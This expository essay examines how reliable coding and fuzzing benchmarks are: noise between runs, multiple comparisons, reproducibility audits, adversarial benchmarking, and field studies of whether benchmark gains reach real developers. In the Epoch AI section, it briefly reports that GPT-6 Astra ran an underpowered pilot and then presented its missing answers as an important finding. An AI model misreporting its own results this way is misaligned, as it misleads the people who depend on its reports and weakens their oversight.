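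The invented group's results table lists only totals, 86 fixes for last year's tool and 92 for the new technique, which isn't enough to run the test. If the new technique fixed every bug that last year's tool fixed and six more, p is 0.03. If it fixed 23 bugs that the tool missed but missed 17 that the tool fixed, the gain is still six bugs, but p is 0.43. The group could easily publish a list of the bugs each method fixed, which would let readers tell these cases apart.

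Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out how much such comparisons help. The uncertainty in a score has two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

A model's benchmark score varies with the choice of problems (data variance) and with the different answers the model gives to the same problem (prediction variance). For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a difference in overall scores must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging each model's results over many answers to every problem can lower it further, to 2 to 4 points. Averaging removes only the prediction variance, so reducing the remaining uncertainty requires more problems.

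### Identical runs with different scores

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at the 500 problems. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. One agent scored 21.4% on its worst run and 26.4% on its best with the same setup.

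Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs varied just as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures. Many researchers assume that one run is enough at temperature 0, because the model should always pick the likeliest word. But rounding differs slightly depending on how a server groups its requests, which can change which word the model picks, and one changed word early on can send an agent to a different file. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

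*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, found the same thing by accident. It compared an agent working alone with one that got feedback from a simulated user after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one setup and failed in the other. If the invented group's results varied as much, 46 of its 400 bugs would change between pass and fail across two identical runs. Those changes would partly cancel out, but the totals would still typically differ by about seven bugs, more than the gain the group wants to report.

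This variation comes mostly from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. A developer who wants a dependable tool might care more about those 16 than the average. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@k. One of their agents solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

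The number of runs a study needs depends on the size of the gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ points, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points, each system needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a two-point gain and 36 for a one-point gain, the same figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes from Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis. The invented group would need 16 runs of each method to confirm 1.5 points, and even then would have confirmed it only for those 400 bugs.

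Some researchers do report the noise in their results. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications, ran the closed models three times each and warns that a gap of 0.001 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 is not meaningful because each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. The benchmark can still separate tiers of models that are 0.05 or more apart. A lead can also depend on very few tasks. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, but its advantage on a single task was 0.300. Recalculating the lead with each task left out in turn would reveal this dependence.

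### Many tries and one result

Researchers can also produce false gains by making many comparisons. If 24 tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and no technique is really better, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. Suppose the three smallest of 24 p-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, three results look significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps two and Bonferroni keeps one.

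Reporting only the best setting has a similar effect, even when no formal test is run. A doctoral student who tries 20 variants of an idea and reports the best one will probably report a gain even if none of them helps. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 equally good variants will on average score 2.8 points above its true level.

Repeated tuning against one test set can cause adaptive overfitting, even when every paper is careful. A team that evaluates each new version of its tool on the same benchmark keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of these changes are real improvements, while others only suit the benchmark's problems. As Böhme explains, the evaluations are then no longer independent, so the score can keep rising while performance on a hidden set of similar problems stays the same or falls.

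Böhme mentions one technical defence, the "reusable holdout", which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. A program compares the developers' score on their own tuning data with their score on hidden test data. It shows them the tuning score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it shows the hidden score with random noise added. Developers then learn whether they have overfitted but very little about particular test problems. The method requires someone to keep the test data hidden, which is impossible for a benchmark that is already on GitHub.

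A reader can look for signs of each problem:

| Source of false gain | How it shows in a paper | What to report instead |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | One score per system and no mention of repeats | The mean and spread over several runs |
| Many comparisons | A large table with a few significant cells, which the abstract then features | The number of tests, with corrected p-values |
| Best setting | Different settings for each dataset, and no separate tuning data | The number of variants, and the score of one chosen on other data |
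| Repeated tuning | Steady small gains on one benchmark that don't appear on others | The score on new problems collected in the same way |

The last is the hardest to detect from a single paper, because the tuning may have taken place over years and in several groups.

### Fuzzers and their unstable rankings

Researchers have studied in detail how reliable rankings are for fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Most fuzzers use no language model, but evaluating them involves the same choices of measure, test programs and number of runs. The obvious measure is the number of bugs found, but bugs are rare, so researchers often use coverage instead, which is the amount of the program's code that the inputs reach.

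*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reviewed 32 papers and found that none had followed every step of a sound evaluation. After more than 50,000 hours of computing, it concluded that skipping steps could easily lead to wrong conclusions. The field has improved since, but not enough. A 2024 review of 150 papers, summarised by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, found that over 60% contained no statistical test.

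In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) examined whether code coverage is a fair substitute for bugs found. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours at a time, with 20 repeats, and reduced 341,595 bug reports to 235 different bugs. A fuzzer that covered more code generally also found more bugs. But the rankings of fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage was worse at finding bugs on 10% to 15% of programs.

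One might conclude that researchers should count bugs and ignore coverage. Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?*, tested this in 2026 by checking how well bug counts agree with themselves. They split a set of test programs randomly into halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and calculated the agreement between the two rankings,

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of fuzzers and d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. If four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one half and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the other, Σd² is 4 and the agreement is 0.6. They averaged this over thousands of random splits for two benchmarks: FuzzBench, which Google developed, and Magma, into which its creators had put 138 known bugs.

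| Ranking on one half, ranking on the other | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs, bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage, bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicts which fuzzer will find the most bugs in new programs better than bug counts do. On Magma, the two predict about equally well. When bug rankings from single FuzzBench programs were compared, their agreement was 0.07, so a bug ranking from one program barely predicts the ranking on another.

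High agreement shows that a measure is consistent, but not that it measures the right thing. The table also helps explain the 2022 result. Psychologists estimate how closely two noisy measures would agree without the noise by dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Magma that gives 0.61 / √(0.78 × 0.60), or about 0.9. For FuzzBench it gives slightly more than 1. A real correlation can't exceed 1, but the result suggests that noise could account for most of the disagreement between overall rankings. The conflicts on individual programs may still be real.

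Coverage measurements are also noisy. Zhang and colleagues found nine FuzzBench experiments from 2021 that had compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. The coverage ranking was the same in all nine experiments for only one program. In one case, a fuzzer came second in one experiment and ninth in another. Some of this variation is harmless, because on several programs all the fuzzers reach almost the same code and a tiny difference changes their order. Averaging over many programs also steadies the ranking, which is why Madadi and colleagues found strong agreement.

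Starting the random number generator from the same value doesn't solve the problem. Popular fuzzers spend more time on inputs that run quickly, so a small delay on the computer changes which input comes next, and the runs drift apart. Repeating the experiment works but is expensive. Five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each, take 55,200 hours of processor time. Zhang and colleagues estimate the number of runs needed as

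n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − 1/2)²,

where P is the improvement in percent, CV is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the mean, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To detect a 5% improvement when runs vary by 10%, each fuzzer needs about 94 runs on that program.

Zhang and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this routinely. They recommend a small pilot study to find programs that separate fuzzers clearly. That saves computing time, but researchers who choose programs after seeing how their own fuzzer does on them could easily pick the ones where it does best. Running the pilot with only existing fuzzers would be safer.

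### Whether anyone can check the result

Readers can check whether a claimed gain is just noise only if they have the data, and often the code as well. *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. Two people checked each paper for nine kinds of issue.

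A review of papers found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. Of the 83 papers whose experiments produced repeated results, 32 reported how much those results varied. Forty-six papers used formal significance tests, with a median of 24 tests and a maximum of 704 per paper, and 28 of those papers corrected for the number of tests. With 704 tests at the usual 5% threshold and no correction, about 35 differences would look significant even if none were real.

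Sixty-seven papers linked to their data or identified it precisely, but only 19 linked to their code. The median paper scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether someone else could repeat the work.

The total of 427 issues overstates the papers' problems. It includes 50 papers behind a paywall, which is inconvenient for readers but doesn't make a result wrong. The most common issue, in 68 papers, was the use of metrics such as F1 that Destefanis and colleagues consider misleading, though many researchers would defend F1 when they report it with precision and recall. Failing to report the spread of results or share the code is harder to excuse.

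The audit also bears on junkification, because its reviewers read papers from different years in full. The number of issues per paper showed no trend over the five years, so there is no sign that evaluations of defect prediction were rapidly getting worse, or that they were improving. With about 20 papers a year, the audit could have missed a small change. Two of the 101 papers contained phrases such as "novel insects" in place of "new bugs", which suggests that someone had disguised copied text by translating it back and forth.

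Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to software engineering. They took 394 from an earlier literature review and 246 from recent editions of ICSE, FSE and ASE, and checked each paper and its files for seven kinds of problem, including missing code, poorly described data and unspecified software versions. Language models add further problems, such as unpublished prompts and models that change or disappear.

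Siddiq and colleagues report modest improvement in recent years but persistent gaps in available files, software environments, version numbers and instructions. Conferences award badges to papers whose supporting files pass a check, but these badges often showed only that the files existed, not that the code would run. Siddiq and colleagues judged the code by inspecting files and instructions, so their study shows how many papers lack what someone would need to repeat the work, not how many results would fail to hold up.

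### Searching for counterexamples

More runs and better statistics can show that a technique has a higher average on a benchmark, but a developer can't learn from them when to use it. In his keynote, Böhme proposes "adversarial benchmarking", in which researchers try to find where their own technique fails.

Böhme's argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should test a theory by trying to refute it, because false theories can collect plenty of favourable evidence. Böhme points out that software testers already look for bugs instead of collecting examples of a program working. He compares relying on a fixed benchmark to publishing a test suite with the specification of a network protocol and expecting it to find the bugs in every future implementation. New techniques will have weaknesses that the benchmark's designers didn't have in mind when they chose the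 problems.

*Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) discusses a fuzzer to which researchers had added gradient descent, a standard method of mathematical optimisation, along with some related changes. The fuzzer did extremely well on a benchmark called LAVA-M. Zeller and colleagues later pointed out that all of LAVA-M's planted bugs depended on particular 32-bit values. The fuzzer was finding these values with an older trick, one of the related changes, and gradient descent had contributed little. A single test on bugs of another kind might have revealed this before publication.

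Böhme also wants researchers to draw a "map of effectiveness", a description of the conditions under which each technique does best. Wolff and colleagues developed a way to do this for fuzzers. They ran four fuzzers on 11 programs, 24 times each, and started each repeat from a different random collection of example inputs. They then fitted a regression of the form

predicted rank = a + b × program size + c × coverage of the starting inputs + …,

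with separate values of a, b and c for each fuzzer. If one fuzzer's rank gets worse as programs grow and another's improves, the equations predict the size at which they change places. LibFuzzer did relatively better on small programs and AFL++ on large ones.

The starting inputs can matter even more. On one image-colour library, AFL++ came first and LibFuzzer last when all four fuzzers started from inputs that LibFuzzer had generated. When they started from inputs generated by AFL, the ancestor of AFL++, LibFuzzer rose to second place and AFL came last. The chance that a run of AFL would beat a run of LibFuzzer fell from 85% to less than 1%. Two papers, each using one of these sets of inputs, could have reported large, statistically significant results that contradicted each other.

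Wolff and colleagues' findings are less certain for program size than for starting inputs. They varied the starting inputs in every repeat, but they tested only 11 programs and so had only 11 program sizes to compare. Large programs may also differ from small ones in other ways.

The invented repair group could draw a simple map from the results it already has. Its technique depends on past fixes for similar bugs, so it would be natural to sort the 400 bugs by how many such fixes the project contains:

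| Similar past fixes | Bugs | Fixed by last year's tool | Fixed by new technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 45 (25%) | 36 (20%) |
| One or two | 120 | 25 (21%) | 27 (23%) |
| Three or more | 100 | 16 (16%) | 29 (29%) |

The overall gain is still six bugs, but the table is more useful than the total because a company can work out what share of its own bugs falls into each row. For an old project where 60% of bugs have three or more similar fixes and the rest are split evenly between the other rows, the new technique should fix about 26% and last year's tool about 19%. For a new project with almost no history, last year's tool is the better choice.

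The group should choose the categories before looking at the results, because anyone who divides 400 bugs in enough ways will find some category in which the new technique does better. It should then look for counterexamples within the favourable row. For instance, the three past fixes might all add a check for a missing value when the new bug needs something else, and developers should know if the technique copies the old fix anyway.

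### What this would cost and who would reward it

Wolff and colleagues' experiment took about 25,000 hours of processor time, which many university groups can't afford, while sorting 400 existing results takes a few days at most. Böhme thinks coding agents could take over much of the work, since they can already help to rerun published experiments. He also wants tools that automatically try to refute a paper's main claims. This would make failures easier to find, though someone would still have to decide which of them matter.

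Every technique fails on some input, so an unlimited search for failures will always find one. A list of bizarre programs that a repair tool cannot fix could be as unrealistic as the tidiest benchmark. Even one rare failure may matter in security, because attackers look for them, but a developer using code completion can ignore a failure that occurs once a year. Researchers should therefore report both the failures and how common the failure conditions are in real projects. The average score also remains useful, particularly to someone who has to choose one tool for everything.

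Authors may worry more about reviewers than about computing time. If a group publishes the table above, a hostile reviewer can object that the technique does worse than an old tool on 45% of the bugs. A competing group can avoid that objection by reporting only the six-bug gain. Böhme acknowledges that both authors and reviewers tend to prefer strong positive results, and asks reviewers to invite, and even request, an account of a technique's limits. Preregistration, in which reviewers accept a study before its results exist, would remove part of the risk.

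*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) similarly asks machine-learning researchers to state where they expect an idea to work, name at least one way it could fail and include at least one test outside its intended range. It also asks reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score, and argues that small, targeted experiments would help researchers with little money, who can't compete on large benchmarks.

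These are proposals, and neither Böhme nor Diaz-Rodriguez offers data on whether reviewers treat papers that openly report failures better or worse. Without such data, a doctoral student who needs publications has good reason to be cautious. The safest approach is probably to present the map as the main result. "Our technique fixes 29% of bugs in projects with a long history of similar fixes, compared with 16% for the best earlier tool" is a stronger claim than a gain of 1.5 points, and a reviewer who reaches the first row of the table will already know why the technique loses there.

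## Checking whether benchmark gains reach real software

An analysis of where a repair technique works still covers only 400 old bugs. To learn whether developers would fix more bugs with the technique, or fix them sooner, researchers have to let developers use it and measure the results.

### What a direct test needs

To test directly whether benchmark gains carry over to real software, researchers can give developers two techniques with different benchmark scores and compare the benchmark gain with the gain in practice, such as the number of extra bugs fixed per week. A single pair can show only whether the technique with the higher score also does better in practice. With many pairs, researchers can also see whether larger benchmark gains bring larger practical gains, and how small a benchmark gain can be before it no longer predicts a practical one.

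Most field studies of AI tools compare developers who have a tool with developers who have none. A large difference shows that the tool is useful, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark ranks the available tools in the right order.

Four designs are available, listed here from the strongest evidence of cause to the weakest:

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
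| Randomised trial | Chance decides which developer or task gets which technique | That the technique caused the difference | Usually small and short, and people may avoid the condition they dislike |
| Staged rollout | Groups start at different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison | A cause, if the groups would otherwise have changed alike | Developers often pick their own starting date |
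| Usage logs | Software records what developers accept, edit or delete | What people choose during real work | People may choose things that don't help them |
| Observation | Researchers compare output before and after, or users with non-users | That output changed | Something else may have changed it |

The order isn't strict. If a code editor randomly chooses which of two models answers each request, its logs record a randomised trial, but the trial measures only what developers accept.

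### Better and worse models in programmers' hands

One early test had nearly the right design, although its models are now several generations old. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks in a web editor. Each person worked either without AI or with one of seven models, which completed code or answered questions in a chat window. The models didn't see the task unless the participant typed it in. Because the models had clearly different benchmark scores, differences in score could be set against differences in speed:

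| Chat models compared | Relative lead on HumanEval | Participants' speed advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, further benchmark gains may have little practical value. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both intervals include a 15% advantage, so the two steps could have helped equally. GPT-4o didn't make people significantly faster than GPT-3.5 either, but the researchers tested it later, on a separate group, because it came out after the rest of the study.

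The differences in task time did broadly agree with the benchmarks. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The two versions of CodeLlama-7b, the lowest-scoring models, added 10 seconds, while the others saved between 60 and 78. Only the saving from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people finished.

The effect of AI also seemed to depend on the type of task. Participants with AI were 26.3% quicker at manipulating data and 17.1% quicker at changing existing code, but 11.4% slower at algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but if it is right, the models helped programmers least on the benchmark's problems.

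METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar design and much stronger models. Participants randomly received either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they got there about 1.8 times as fast.

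This is close to a direct test of transfer. Everyone gets an AI model, so nobody has a reason to drop out to avoid working without one. But the test covers only one pair of models and one task. The task also has a numerical target, so it resembles a benchmark problem that a person works on with a model. Developers who have to work out what a customer wants, or persuade a colleague to accept a change, might gain less from the newer model.

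### Rankings from developers' own choices

A cheaper approach is to let developers choose between models while they work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a free extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that shows two code completions from different models. The developer accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension put the two completions in random order and showed them only when both were ready, so that neither position nor speed would favour a model.

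To turn votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues gave each model i a strength β(i) and fitted the formula

P(i beats j) = e^β(i) / (e^β(i) + e^β(j)).

A model whose strength is 0.4 higher than its rival's should win about 60% of their votes.

They compared this ranking with three static coding benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The rank correlations were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15, so the benchmarks were almost no use for predicting which model developers would prefer. Correlations with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat answers, were higher, at 0.62 for coding questions and 0.48 overall. Smaller models tended to rank higher on the static benchmarks than in developers' votes.

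This result seems to conflict with Hardt's argument that rankings hold even when scores don't. But ten models is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, a rank correlation of 0.10 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. All ten were also strong models for their time, and Chi and colleagues put five of them in one tier because they were so close. Benchmarks could fail to order these ten and still separate all of them from much weaker models.

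The task also differed, because editor completions often fill a gap in the middle of existing code, which many chat models had not learned to do. When Chi and colleagues changed the prompt so that models repeated some of the surrounding code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a gap-filling test rose from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. A benchmark that asks for whole programs can't predict a ranking that depends on how models are prompted to fill gaps.

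Votes also have a construct validity problem, because developers took a median of seven seconds to vote, which is enough time to notice that code looks right but not to discover a bug. In the RealHumanEval study, people accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's completions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, though they worked faster with the 34b models. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the more popular model is more useful.

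### Leading models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index of each model's general ability, and has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Graders used the same criteria they would use for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

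*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index. None met the standard for employees, so even the highest index scores didn't mean that a model could take over this work.

An overall index can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on the whole index (166 to 164) but lower on the software engineering part (164 to 167). So a buyer should look at the benchmarks closest to the intended work. Even those benchmarks wouldn't have been enough here, since the two models tied on Epoch's tasks in October despite the three-point difference in software engineering.

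Some failures are hard to capture with automatic tests. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Its code ran, so a test that checked only for working code would have passed it.

The trial casts more doubt on general indexes than on coding benchmarks, because much of Epoch's work isn't software development and the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch wrote the tasks and graded the answers itself. It also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing mastered tasks keeps the focus on what models can't do, but it makes the average score rise more slowly than the amount of work they can take over.

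### Developers with and without AI

METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is probably the best-known evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee useful tools. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The trial ran from February to June, and by July a very simple agent was scoring 65% on SWE-bench Verified.

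The trial showed that AI tools could do well on real GitHub issues and still slow down people who knew their projects. It didn't compare two models, so it can't show whether developers would have lost less time with a higher-scoring model.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. This shift from slower to faster is consistent with the models' rising scores reflecting real improvement, but neither interval rules out a small slowdown.

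METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured, because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part at all. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. A drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

A developer's choice of which tasks to include in a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, an overall saving of 23%. If the developer leaves out half of the second group, the trial covers 80 tasks and shows an average saving of 16%. No statistical test on those 80 tasks could detect that the other 20 were left out.

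Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR is considering several replacements. One is to randomise developers instead of tasks. This stops people from holding back particular tasks, but it gives them more reason to drop out and requires more people to detect the same effect. Another is to give everyone the same task, as in the Fable 5 pilot.

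### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records can cover far more work than a paid trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

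To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is

(26/20) / (22/20) = 1.18,

a gain of 18% instead of 30%. By this method, AI raised output by about 1.46 times at the level of use developers had reached in April 2026. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at about the same time. AI may have caused some of it, for instance through automatic code review, so He and colleagues put the full effect somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

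The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, the opposite of what we would expect if people were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet a public target. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. However, many problems don't lead to reverts, such as working code that is hard to maintain. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so some faults may remain undiscovered.

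Anthropic released three models during the study. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, did much better than earlier models on coding benchmarks. If those gains carried over to real software, AI users should have pulled further ahead of non-users after each release. He and colleagues estimated the extra change after each release at +17%, −1% and −22%, none of them statistically significant. A made-up release date in a month with no new model gave +9%, so the method couldn't distinguish a real release from no release.

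The study didn't detect transfer, but it couldn't rule it out. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the logs didn't record which model anyone used. The estimate also excluded any improvement shared by users and non-users. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't significant.

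### More code than releases

A merged pull request is closer to finished software than a passed test, but users benefit only once they install a release that includes the change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared changes in output between those who adopted AI tools and matched developers who hadn't. Cumulatively, commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents and 180% once they also had agents that work on their own.

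The gains shrank as the work got closer to users. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that people's work has become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows what this implies. Let M be the amount of work that AI speeds up and H the amount that still depends on people, such as testing, review and deciding what to build. If both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

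output = (½ × M⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If M rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited M would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a very large gain in writing code can produce a small gain in software.

Benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench measure code generation, which has already become much faster. Even a genuine gain on them may change little for users, because writing code is no longer what delays releases. On this evidence, a modest improvement in reviewing or testing could be worth more than a large one in generation, though as Chandra pointed out, code review has no widely used benchmark.

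The study doesn't show that better-scoring models failed to help. Each newer kind of tool was associated with more commits than the last, and a 30% increase in releases is large. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and those about to start a busy period may have been more eager to do so. Commits are a rough measure, since an agent may commit more often than a person would.

### New generations and small gains

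Models' progress outside the benchmarks is evidence that their benchmark gains were not an illusion. In 2021, Codex could solve short puzzles, but not reliably. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

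Models now write a great deal of production code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI projects, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, stresses that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but estimates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with it.

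AI agents' scores on paid freelance work show a similar rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects, not all of them software, on which an agent's work was at least as good as a human's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test first appeared. Opus 4.6 later scored 4.17%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Memorised GitHub fixes can't explain this rise, though part of it came from better agent software. Fable 5's work was still worse than the human's on about five in six projects.

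There is good evidence that large benchmark gains across generations of models came with large gains in use, but this doesn't show that any particular benchmark was a good predictor of those gains. Benchmark scores and usefulness have both risen over time, and any two things that rise over time will be correlated. Almost any coding benchmark would have ranked the models of 2026 above those of 2021.

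A typical paper claims a much smaller gain. The invented repair group beat last year's tool by 1.5 points, with the same language model in both. By the earlier reasoning about Goodhart's law, differences between model generations are large enough to show despite a benchmark's quirks, but a lead of a few points within one generation may come mostly from those quirks. The success of coding models is therefore weak evidence for the group's claim.

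A field trial could hardly settle the matter either. Suppose developers take two hours to fix a bug, with a standard deviation of two hours, and every extra automatic fix saves the whole two hours. Fixing 1.5 more bugs per hundred then saves an average of 1.8 minutes per bug. The formula for repeated benchmark runs, 15.7 × σ² / d², also works here, and gives

15.7 × (120 / 1.8)² ≈ 70,000

bugs for each method. With 400 bugs per method, or 800 in total, the smallest saving that the trial could reliably detect would be about 24 minutes, or 20%. Comparing bugs of similar difficulty would reduce these numbers, but probably not by enough to make the trial practical.

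Saving 1.8 minutes per bug would save 30,000 hours a year at a company that fixes a million bugs, and such a company might have enough data to detect the difference. For everyone else, a more realistic plan is to combine several small improvements and test the combination. If ten techniques each add 1.5 points and the gains accumulate, developers should notice. If the combined tool is no better in use than the old one, at least some of the ten papers were wrong about what their gains meant.

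### Why universities rarely run these tests

The first obstacle is access, because companies own most of the logs that show what developers accept, how long they work and what they later undo. Chi and colleagues got around this by offering free use of good models in return for votes, but they had to let people withhold their code, and published only a small set of examples they had checked by hand.

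Developers' time is expensive. If 800 tasks take two hours each, wages come to $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150, excluding the cost of the models. METR's experience also suggests that saving money on wages can damage the data. Students are cheaper and easier to recruit, but a study that uses them will show less about experienced developers working on code they know.

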